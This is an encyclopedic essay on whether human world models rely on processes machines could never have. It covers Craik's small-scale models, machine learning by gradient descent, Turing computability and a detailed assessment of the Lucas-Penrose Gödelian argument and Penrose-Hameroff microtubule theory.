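# Whether human models of the world depend on processes that machines could never have

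## World models in people and in machines

A world model is an internal structure that a system uses to predict events and the effects of actions it might take. Many cognitive scientists think people rely on such models constantly, and engineers now build computer systems that learn something similar from data. Some philosophers, biologists and mathematicians hold that human world models come from a process no machine could have, so machines will always fall short. Others think engineers could copy the process or get the same results from a different one. "Machine" in this dispute usually means a programmed digital computer, with or without a robot body, though a few of the arguments concern any artefact, even an engineered organism.

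Suppose a woman walks into a kitchen and sees a cup near the edge of the table. The cup is still, but she expects that a push would knock it off and that it would break on the tiles, so she moves it to the middle without ever testing her prediction.

Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in separating three levels of reasoning. At the level of association, she has noticed that cups near edges often end up on the floor. At the level of intervention, she can work out what a push would do, even to a cup she has never seen anyone push. At the level of counterfactuals, she can say afterwards that the cat would have knocked the cup off if she had left it there. Association alone would not give her a world model as defined above, because that definition requires her to be able to predict what would happen if she acted.

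Some researchers use the term less strictly. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale that Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed, with the solar system as its example. The lowest level is a look-up table of stored answers to a fixed list of questions. A map of the planets can be used to answer more questions, and an orrery (a clockwork model with moving planets) still more. A simulator that includes gravity can also be used to work out, for example, how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. The woman's model of the cup seems to belong near the top of the scale, because she can adjust it for a paper cup or a sticky table without seeing either.

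### Craik's small-scale model

The idea is older than computers. *What are mental models?* traces it to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as making a diagram of a situation and experimenting on it in the mind. Its best-known form comes from the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he suggested that an organism has in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise.

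Craik broke prediction into three steps. A person translates outside events into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into events. He supposed that the symbols in the brain are patterns of nerve activity. The sight of the cup would produce one pattern, which would produce a second that stands for a broken cup, and the second pattern would move the arm.

He used "model" to mean a physical or chemical system whose parts relate to one another as the parts of the imitated process do, in the respects that matter at the time. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it predicts the height of the water by adding up oscillations of different frequencies in much the way the tide does.

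Craik used that example to argue that prediction is not unique to minds. He granted that the flexibility of human prediction is hard to imitate. He also allowed that vitalists, who think life and mind are something apart from matter, might be right, but remarked that mechanical explanations ought then to fail somewhere we can find.

Engineers came to the idea through the problem of controlling systems. *Business World Model* (2026) cites a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." Early AI programs planned with models that programmers wrote by hand. By the late twentieth century, researchers were proposing models that programs could learn. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained programs to choose actions using a compressed model that a neural network had learned from data.

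### How a person's model forms

Part of the human world model is present at birth. Newborns can detect faces and tell the movement of living things from other movement. Since a fetus sees very little, *How to grow a self* attributes these abilities to genes shaped by evolution, not to learning. Prediction helps an animal steer its arm, because signals from the moving arm reach the brain late and with noise. *Kick-starting concept formation with intrinsically motivated learning* reports a suggestion that predictors evolved for this purpose and only later helped animals choose actions by their expected effects.

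Genes do not specify each connection in the brain, however. A young child's brain forms many more synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) than it will keep into adulthood, and activity helps determine which ones survive. What a young child sees and does therefore shapes the physical structure that later makes predictions.

Much of what a child sees is the result of her own actions. She drops spoons and pushes cups and watches what happens. *Shared worlds, shared minds* points out that even looking starts with a movement of the eyes. Living things do this learning while they have to stay alive among other living things.

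*The illusion of internal models in biological movement* dissents, arguing that the skilled movement we gain through bodily practice does not rely on internal models. Infants who have learned which slopes they can manage by crawling have to learn this again when they start to walk, though a general model of slopes ought to have carried over. This is decent evidence against one sort of stored model for movement, but weaker evidence about the woman in the kitchen, who is reasoning about a fall that has not happened. It is hard to see how she could do that without something in her head that represents the cup.

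People also learn a good deal about the world from others. A child can learn that cups break by hearing it from her father, or by seeing him snatch one back from the edge of a table. The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the word internalisation for the way people rebuild in their own minds an operation they first met outside. *Interpersonal attunement in social interactions* recasts this as learning to predict the regularities of a social world, including its norms.

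Then the senses correct the model. Suppose the woman nudges the cup and it doesn't move, because someone has glued it down. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential theory of what the brain does next, called predictive coding. In this theory, higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, and the lowest level predicts the signals from the senses. Any difference between the predicted and actual signals travels back up, and each level revises its prediction. Over time the brain adapts to make these errors smaller. Rao and Ballard first proposed this as a model of vision. Its extension to the rest of thought is popular but remains a hypothesis.

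### How a machine's model forms

Most machine world models today are neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part affects the next. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the predictions. Training requires a measure of how wrong a prediction was and a way to change the weights to reduce that error.

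The usual way to adjust a model's weights is gradient descent. Imagine a program with a single weight, *w*, which predicts how far a cup will slide by multiplying *w* by the strength of the push. A push of 2 units moves a real cup 6 centimetres. With *w* at 1, the program predicts 2 centimetres, so it is off by 4 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error, or how fast it changes as *w* changes, is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so a slightly larger *w* would reduce the error. Gradient descent subtracts a small fraction of the slope from *w*. If the fraction is one twentieth, the new weight is 1 + 16/20 = 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28 and the squared error to about 2.07. Further steps bring *w* arbitrarily close to 3, where the prediction is exact.

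In a large network, the computer finds such a slope for each of billions of weights, adjusts all the weights a little, and goes on to the next examples. With that many weights, the process isn't guaranteed to reach the best possible setting, but in practice it often reaches a good one.

The machine's predictions depend on its training data. A language model trains on text by predicting the next word. Given "the cup slid off the table and", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A common measure of its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has claimed that a network trained this way learns a model of the world, because text is a projection of the world. Mitchell contrasts this claim with the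 view of critics who attribute the same performance to approximate retrieval of memorised text. Researchers have since run tests on the question.

Accounts of how people and machines learn are most alike in the role they give to prediction error. *Brain-AI convergence* describes it as critical both to children's development before school and to language models. The paper also describes a later stage of training in which rewards seem mostly to draw out and refine skills that a language model has already learned from prediction.

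Video models work in a similar way, with frames in place of words. A system trained only on video may predict very well how a falling cup will land, but its training data doesn't mark which events resulted from someone's choice. For this reason, some researchers reserve the term "world model" for systems that also take an action as input. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) finds that the definition is still unsettled, with NVIDIA, for instance, stressing the generation of realistic video and other groups stressing action. It identifies their common ground as an internal representation of how an environment changes and how actions affect it.

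A machine can also learn from its own trials, in a robot body or a simulated one. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and adjusts its weights to get more reward. Oh notes that the agent may need huge numbers of trials, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous with real robots, and that it has to start over for a new task. A world model eases both problems. Suppose a robot is facing the cup. One part of its network compresses the camera image into a short list of numbers, the state. Another part takes that state and a possible action and produces a probability distribution over the next state, which the robot can feed back in to predict the step after that. The robot can run "push" and "lift" through the model several times without risking the cup, then do whichever came out better. It can use the same model for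 a different goal.

Taniguchi and colleagues give the error measure for training such a model. It is the sum of two terms, which gradient descent lowers. The first grows when the image the model reconstructs from its state differs from what the camera recorded. The second grows when the state the model infers from the new image differs from the state it predicted from the last state and action.

### Turing machines and what "computable" means

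A clerk with pencil and paper could carry out every step of that training, given far more time than the universe has existed. In this sense, a digital computer only follows rules. The theory of such machines began with a clerk of this kind. In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a man computing a number to a very simple imaginary device, now called a Turing machine.

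A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table specifies what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the example of adding 3 and 4. The tape starts with four 1s for the 3, then a 0, then five 1s for the 4. Each number gets one extra 1 so that zero also has a mark. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right to the 0, changes it to a 1, then returns to the left end and erases another 1. Eight 1s remain, which stand for 7, and no part of the machine needed to know what a number is.

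Turing also showed that a single machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other when given that machine's table on its tape. Apart from its unlimited tape, the universal machine is a simplified design of the modern stored-program computer.

Something is computable if a Turing machine can work it out in a finite number of steps. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so a computable task may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. Some tasks are not computable even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, from a description of any Turing machine and its input, whether that machine will eventually stop. No Turing machine can answer this correctly in every case.

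The Church–Turing thesis, named for Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can do whatever a person can do by what logicians call an effective method. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes this everyday notion as a finite number of exact instructions that give a result in a finite number of steps. A person could carry them out with only paper and pencil, and would need no insight, intuition or ingenuity. Church's exact definition looked very different from Turing's but picked out the same functions, and logicians count this agreement as strong evidence for the thesis. Turing thought the thesis could not be proved, since every argument for it rests in the end on intuition.

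The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by rote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Church's and Turing's arguments do not support claims about what brains or other physical systems do, though people often read such claims into the thesis. The philosopher John Searle, for example, was wrong to write in 1992 that, given Church's thesis, it follows trivially that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. Whether a Turing machine could simulate every physical system is a separate question about the laws of physics, and it is still open. The thesis also sets no limit on human thought, because it does not cover insight and ingenuity and so leaves open whether they are computable.

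### The question

Could a machine ever have a world model that matches a person's in every way that matters, or do human world models depend on a process that no machine could have?

Some people argue from mathematical logic that human thought does things no Turing machine can compute. Others argue that the brain is too complex a system for anyone to capture in a mathematical model, and so for anyone to rebuild in software. Some cognitive scientists and biologists think that no algorithm can pick out what is relevant in an open-ended situation, which has to happen before reasoning can begin. Others think that only an organism that continually produces and maintains itself can know a world, because nothing else has anything at stake. Another group thinks that a world model like ours requires a living body or conscious experience. Opponents of all these views think that nothing rules machines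 out, because a computer could run either the same process or another that does the same job.

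## What a difference must be like for machines never to match it

Human and machine world models form in different ways, but we can infer little from that alone about what machines will never do. For machines always to fall short, three claims must all be true.

The difference condition is that human world models come from a process that machines lack. The dependence condition is that no other process could produce what matters about human world models. The exclusion condition is that no machine could ever have the process. Each condition can hold while the other two fail.

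Two programs can sort the numbers 5, 2, 8, 1 by different processes. Bubble sort goes along the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, which gives 2, 5, 1, 8, then 2, 1, 5, 8, then 1, 2, 5, 8. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half to get 2, 5 and 1, 8, then repeatedly takes the smaller of the numbers at the front of the two halves, which also gives 1, 2, 5, 8. The processes differ, so the difference condition holds. The dependence condition fails because either process produces the sorted list, and the exclusion condition fails because a programmer could rewrite either program to work like the other.

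Flight depends on a particular process, but machines can have that process too. Anything that stays up on wings has to push air downwards, and both birds and aeroplanes do this. Before people had kites or gliders, an observer could have said correctly that birds stayed up by a process no machine had, and that nothing could stay up on wings without it, but he would have been wrong to add that no machine would ever have it.

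An ability that machines could never have may also be one that people lack. No Turing machine can solve the halting problem, for example, and if people can't solve it either, their models of the world can't depend on solving it.

Birds fly with living muscle and feathers that grow. Even if no engineer could ever make a wing like that, aeroplanes would still fly. So a process can be different from anything in a machine, and impossible for machines to have, without being necessary for the ability it supports.

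People often argue that humans model the world differently from machines without arguing that machines could never do the same. *Theory is all you need*, for example, describes human theory-making as "not easily replicable by machines and AI." That may well be true, but theory-making could be hard for machines to replicate without being impossible.

### What a machine might fail to match

Whether a process is necessary always depends on what we want the machine to match. An aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings, but it can't land on a twig. If we care about that ability in a bird, flapping wings may matter.

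The most practical candidate for such a difference is what a world model lets its owner do. The woman in the kitchen can save the cup, and a robot might too, whatever goes on inside it. The robot need not be perfect, since people also misjudge cups. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) sensibly counts a model as adequate if its predictions are accurate enough to rely on in the context where someone needs them.

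We might instead care about the structure of the model. A look-up table and a mechanical model of the solar system could give the same answers to a fixed list of questions about the planets, but only the mechanical model has parts that move as the planets do. Similarly, a machine could predict what cups will do as well as a person can, but represent cups in a way no person would.

A person's model also comes with understanding or experience. The woman knows what a broken cup would mean for her morning, and watching one fall feels like something to her. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that finding a world model in an AI system is not enough to show that the system understands as people do.

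The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a related distinction in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* Some people who think consciousness requires biology believe that computers can't match the broad abilities of conscious animals. Others believe that a computer might match all those abilities and still feel nothing. Engineers could refute the first view by building such a computer, but not the second. Schwitzgebel says that defenders of the first view must show both that some ability is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers could not realistically achieve it, which amounts to requiring dependence and exclusion.

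Human models of the world can also depend on human processes merely by definition. The philosopher Daniel Dennett remarked that a chemically perfect imitation of Château Latour is still a fake, whereas any vodka is real, no matter who made it. The wine's name specifies its origin. If "human world model" means a model with a human history, it is trivially true that no machine will ever have one.

### Four senses of "never"

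In its strongest sense, "never" means that something is logically impossible, as with the halting problem. Suppose a program called H could determine whether any program would stop on any input. A programmer could then write a program called D, which takes the text of a program, uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When D runs on its own text, it runs forever if H's prediction is that it will stop, and stops if H's prediction is that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist, however good the engineering.

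A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible. It would break the law of conservation of energy, so we can rule it out about as firmly as we trust that law.

Other things are impossible only with the mathematics we know. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) suggests that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have thought physics was beyond human understanding because they had no calculus. To show that machines could never do such things, and not just that they can't yet, one would have to show that no other mathematics would make them possible.

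Finally, a task can be too hard in practice. There are about 4 × 10³⁰ round trips through 30 cities, and a computer checking a trillion each second would need roughly ten times the age of the universe to find the shortest. Yet mathematicians have used better methods to find the shortest trip through tens of thousands of cities. An argument that a task is too hard for machines therefore has to consider more than one method.

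These senses are easy to confuse. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) claim that it is mathematically impossible for a machine ever to achieve artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities). Their claim is that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions for a complex system. They don't claim that the system's behaviour would be uncomputable if we had the right equations. Rapaport thinks they show only that current mathematics can't provide what is needed.

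### Storms, calculators and diamonds

Even if a computer could reproduce everything a brain does, some people would reply that it had only simulated a mind. Simulating a system means reproducing its states or behaviour in a model, whereas realising a process means having the process itself. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) illustrates the difference with a flawless simulation of a storm, which gets nobody wet even though it predicts exactly where lightning will strike and how many inches of rain will fall.

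A simulated calculator really adds. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, imagine a program that mimics the logic gates of a desktop calculator and answers 4 when someone types in 2 + 2. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) makes the same point by contrasting a weather model, which produces no rain, with a computer that multiplies, which does calculate.

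Chandaria and colleagues explain this with three levels of description taken from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system does, the steps by which it does it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. A programmer who simulates a system reproduces the steps but not the original material. A simulated hurricane isn't a hurricane because a hurricane has to be made of wind and water, and a digital tikka masala isn't a curry for the same reason. A calculator can be made of silicon or brass gears because only the steps matter, which is also why digital money is real money.

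The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar point with diamonds. A simulated diamond, such as a piece of cut glass, only looks like a diamond. A synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a laboratory. The word "artificial" covers both, so it leaves open whether artificial intelligence would be like the glass or the synthetic diamond.

### Which kind of thing is a world model?

Any structure that does the predicting counts as a world model, so a simulated world model is like a simulated calculator, which really calculates. A simulated tide can't lift a boat, but a program that simulates Kelvin's tide predictor adds up the same oscillations and arrives at the same heights, so it does predict tides. Likewise, a simulated storm is dry, but if it shows exactly where lightning will strike, it is as good a predictive model of a storm as anyone could want.

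The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more general reason in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (1993). He argues that most mental properties survive if we replace the parts of a system but keep the pattern of causes and effects among them. If a surgeon replaced one neuron with a chip that responded to the same inputs in the same way, the rest of the brain would carry on as before. Digestion doesn't survive such replacement, because a stomach with enough of its parts replaced by metal no longer breaks down food. Chalmers makes an exception for mental properties that depend partly on the surroundings. The woman can't know that the cup is on the table if someone has taken it away, whatever her brain is doing. If Chalmers is right, a computer with the right pattern would have the other mental properties too. This is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is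 defined by what it does, whatever it is made of.

One argument for a permanent difference between humans and machines starts from a doubt about whether computers compute anything on their own. The voltage in a chip varies continuously, and engineers decide which voltages count as 1 and which as 0. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that symbolic computation always needs a "mapmaker," an experiencing agent who divides continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. He concludes that programs can simulate consciousness but not realise it. One could extend this argument to world models and say that a tide-predicting machine makes predictions only for the person who reads its dial, whereas a person needs nobody else to interpret her model of the world.

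Chalmers has answered a similar doubt, raised by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who suggested that almost any object counts as running almost any program because an observer can label the object's successive states to suit. Chalmers replies that the labels also have to fit what would happen in cases that never arise. If the program's table has state A leading to state B, the object must be such that it would go to B if it were in A, and the same applies to every other line of the table. A working computer meets that standard regardless of who observes it, but there is no reason to think a wall does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) tries to make the standard more exact, but deciding which labels to allow turns out to involve what the states represent, which leaves some room for Lerchner's argument.

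Still, when a robot moves the cup because of its own predictions, nobody is reading its output either. The calculator seems the better comparison for prediction and action, and people who disagree should be able to name something the robot will get wrong.

The storm example doesn't settle whether a machine could have experiences because, as Chandaria and colleagues point out, it rests on the disputed assumption that consciousness depends on physical material. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) grants that a film of a brain isn't conscious, but denies that this rules out consciousness in a physical machine whose parts have the right causal organisation.

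### What counts as a machine

If people are machines, then machines can obviously have human world models. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes Turing's wish to exclude "men born in the usual manner" for this reason, and restricts the question to things that are "made, not grown." An engineered organism would be both made and grown, so it's unclear whether the question covers it.

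What counts as a machine makes a large difference to the exclusion condition. If "machine" means a programmed digital computer, a defender of exclusion has to show only that running a program could never be enough. Lerchner argues this about consciousness, without claiming that consciousness requires biology. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) attributes much the same position to John Searle, who rejected the idea that a program alone could produce a mind.

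If an engineered organism counts as a machine, it is much harder to defend the claim that machines could never have the process. Every human body already has it, and grew it from ordinary matter. Unless something non-physical is at work, the process is physically possible, and the only remaining argument is that people could never produce it on purpose. Landgrebe and Smith argue this in a passage of their book that Rapaport quotes. They describe a machine as inanimate and without living cells, and say that nobody could engineer life because nobody could model its working parts well enough. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine* argues instead that anyone who built the real process would have created life, not a conscious AI. That may be right as a point about words, but it gives up the claim that no artefact could have the process.

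Supporters of the main views disagree about which process matters, what machines would lack without it and how strong a "never" they can defend.

| View | Process at issue | What machines could not match | Sense of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thought is not computable | Mathematical insight that no algorithm captures | What people can do, above all in mathematics | Logically impossible for a Turing machine |
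| The brain is too complex to model | The activity of the whole brain and body as a complex system | What people can do in new, open-ended situations | Mathematically impossible, for Landgrebe and Smith; impossible with known mathematics, on Rapaport's reading |
| No algorithm can find what is relevant | Picking out what matters before reasoning begins | What people can do in open-ended situations | Logically impossible for any algorithm |
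| Only self-producing organisms can know a world | An organism's continual production and maintenance of itself | Understanding of a world in which something is at stake | Logically or physically impossible for a computer, depending on the version; harder to defend for an engineered organism |
| A living body or conscious experience is required | Life in a body, or experience itself | Understanding and experience | Logically impossible for a program alone, in the strongest versions; open for some other artefacts |
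| Nothing rules machines out | None that engineers could not copy or replace | Nothing in principle | None, though some tasks may prove too hard in practice |

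## The view that human thought is not computable

In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of formal rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Some people infer that mathematicians, who can recognise truths the rules cannot prove, must be doing something no computer can do. The philosopher John Lucas argued this in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If they are right, people have an ability that is logically impossible for any Turing machine.

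### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, all exact enough for a computer to check any proof. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for proving that something is true of every whole number. A system is consistent if nobody could derive both a statement and its denial from it. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system would also yield 0 = 1.

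Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He then constructed a statement, G, which is true exactly when no number is the code of a proof of G. If the system proved G, some number would be the code of that proof. The system could confirm this by calculation, so it would also prove that G is false, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, which means that no number is the code of a proof of G, and so G is true.

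His second theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency. As the logician Feferman (1995) explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, such a system can still prove that if it is consistent, then G is true. Most of the dispute is about the condition that the system is consistent.

Penrose prefers a version about programs, which comes from Turing. Suppose program A stops only when a computation it is given would run forever. We can apply A to itself, much as in the proof about the halting problem, to construct a computation that would stop only if it ran forever. We have therefore shown that this computation runs forever, which A can never establish.

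### The arguments of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a statement G that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
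4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of her mind.
5. The same goes for any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model of a mind.

Lucas argues that adding G to the machine's axioms does not solve the problem, because it creates a different machine with its own G. Even a machine with a rule for adding such statements endlessly has a G that the rule does not add.

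Penrose's main argument, in both books, is more careful:

1. Suppose that mathematicians find out which computations run forever by following some program A, and that they can know A is sound, meaning it never gives a wrong answer.
2. They can construct from A a computation that runs forever, although A cannot establish that it does.
3. Because they know A is sound, they can see that this computation runs forever.
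4. So A does not include all their methods, which contradicts the supposition.

Penrose's argument shows only that mathematicians don't follow a program they could know to be sound. Many of his critics accept this conclusion. To show that mathematicians follow no program at all, he also has to rule out a sound program that no one could know to be sound.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

Both arguments require a person to know that the machine's system is consistent. If she doesn't, she knows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. We have good reasons to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but it would be much harder to justify that belief about a program that did everything a mathematician's brain does.

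The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pressed this point in 1967. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he concluded that either no formal system captures everything people can do in arithmetic, or one does and people can't comprehend its specification. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him work out the Gödel sentence G of a very complicated system. But writing out G is routine once someone has the program. The hard part is knowing whether G is true, and it is unclear how helpers would supply that knowledge. In *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003) granted Benacerraf's point that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones.

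Putnam (1995), in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, imagines a program as long as the New York telephone book. The program might generate exactly the rules that a mathematician consciously relies on and knows to be sound, without anyone being able to tell that it does. Putnam accuses Lucas of confusing the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent with the enormously complicated statement about numbers that we would get by applying Gödel's construction to the program. A person could be confident of the first and have no idea whether the second is true. According to Putnam, Penrose considers programs simple enough to grasp and programs too long to write down, but misses those that we could write down but not understand.

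Penrose (1996) replied that a hidden program of this kind is logically possible but far-fetched. He argued that our ancestors' survival never depended on subtle questions about infinite sets, so natural selection is unlikely to have produced a program that answers them correctly. He thought it more likely that evolution favoured a general quality of "understanding" that is not computable. He added that if engineers built a robot mathematician, they would know the procedures that produced it, however complicated the result.

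Neither reply seems strong. Natural selection could just as well have favoured a general, computable ability to learn and reason, with set theory as a by-product. Engineers know exactly how gradient descent works, but they can't infer from this whether a network they trained will ever contradict itself.

Other critics deny that mathematicians are consistent. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error until 1890. Lucas says such errors are "mistakes rather than set policies," since people withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. Penrose likewise says he is concerned with what mathematicians could establish in principle, after correcting their errors. Putnam answers that a program which imitates mathematicians who change their minds must also be able to revise its conclusions, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such programs.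 He also objects that an ideal mathematician is not an actual one, so if no program captures ideal mathematics, this shows something about our standards but not necessarily about anyone's brain.

Feferman criticizes Penrose's argument, though he too finds it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer. He corrects several of Penrose's statements about logic and grants that the corrections don't affect the main argument, but says the argument didn't strengthen his own view. He prefers Gödel's more cautious conclusion of 1951, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that nobody could ever solve. Gödel seems to have favoured the first alternative, but his theorem doesn't exclude the second.

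### "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* also has an argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect a program and find it sound. Most reviewers overlooked it. The philosopher David Chalmers did not, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, calls it the more interesting one. With Penrose's later clarification, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my methods of mathematical proof, or "I am F" for short.
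2. I trust my methods, so if I am F, then F is sound. F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F," is then sound too.
3. So if I am F, the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel statement.
5. But I have just reached that statement using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F, which is all F′ contains. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers blames the contradiction on the trust in step 2. Suppose a mathematician is absolutely certain that her beliefs are consistent, and consider the sentence S, which means "she does not believe S." If she believed S, she would be aware of believing it, and so would contradict herself. She can work this out, and she is certain that she never contradicts herself, so she concludes that she doesn't believe S. But that is what S means, so she now believes S and has contradicted herself. This contradiction arises without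 assuming that she is a computer. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound, but we can't know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose (1996) answered that the problem comes from letting her hold beliefs about any subject. He imagines an oracle that gives correct verdicts on whether particular computations run forever, and on nothing else. The oracle can trust itself completely without contradiction, because S is not a claim about a computation running forever. But the oracle is not a Turing machine, and the question was whether mathematicians are like it. Someone who thinks we are computers can say that we have good reasons to trust our methods, but not the certainty that step 2 requires. A core objection to Lucas and Penrose in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) is likewise that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

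In a more radical reply, *Provability of Consistency* (2026), the logician Sergei Artemov claims that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency if we define consistency as David Hilbert did in the 1920s. He describes a procedure that takes any number and produces a proof that this number is not the code of a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can prove that the procedure always works. Artemov says this dismantles the Lucas–Penrose argument. But he leaves Gödel's mathematics intact, and we still have to trust the proofs to get from "there is a proof for every number" to "no number is the code of a contradiction." The older objections to the Lucas–Penrose argument don't depend on his result.

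### Penrose and Hameroff on microtubules

If human thought is not computable and the brain is a physical object, then some physical process in the brain is not computable. Penrose accepts this and expects a future theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity to describe such a process.

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states such as two different positions. When someone measures it, only one result appears. Penrose proposes that gravity makes a superposition collapse to a single state without any measurement, and that this happens sooner when the masses are larger or their superposed positions are further apart. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggest that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help give cells their shape. They suppose that the proteins in many microtubules share a superposition, which collapses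 within a fraction of a second. Each collapse would be a moment of conscious experience, and its outcome would be neither random nor computable.

Any stray interaction with the surroundings destroys a superposition, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Nerve cells work over thousandths to tenths of a second, at least ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had assumed much larger displacements than their theory needs. They calculated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and suggested that ordered water around the microtubules could extend this further. Their calculated time is still shorter than the timescale of nerve cells, and closing the gap would require this shielding to work in a warm, wet brain.

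Newer experiments have revived some interest. In 2024, a group led from Howard University reported that networks of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect, at room temperature. The same year, researchers at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This is some evidence that microtubules have a role in anaesthesia. Neither experiment detected a superposition lasting long enough to matter for thought, let alone a process that no Turing machine could simulate.

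Quantum effects alone would not make human thought uncomputable, as Penrose claims it is. An ordinary computer can simulate a standard quantum computer by keeping a list of numbers, one for each combination of states, and updating the list at each step. With 300 quantum bits, the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the simulation would be impossible in practice but still computable in principle. A quantum computer may be far faster at some tasks, but it computes no function that a Turing machine cannot. Penrose therefore relies on new physics, which he says nobody has discovered yet.

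If someone discovered that human thought depends on non-computable physics, digital computers could not reproduce it, but other artefacts might. Engineers could try to build a device that uses the same physics. Lucas similarly allows that a sufficiently complicated construction might answer Gödel's question correctly, though he would then refuse to call it a machine.

### Weights with infinitely many digits

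Another theoretical way to exceed a Turing machine is to use a neural network whose weights have unlimited precision. A digital computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that networks whose weights can be any real number, including those with infinitely many digits and no pattern, can compute things no Turing machine can.

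One example is a network with a weight between 0 and 1 whose hundredth digit is 1 if program number 100 eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for every other program. If the network could read off the digits one by one, it would solve the halting problem, but only by looking up answers already put in the weight. According to *Martin Davis* (2025), the logician Martin Davis objected to claims of this kind, arguing that exceeding what a Turing machine can compute requires dropping the finiteness conditions on which Turing's analysis rests.

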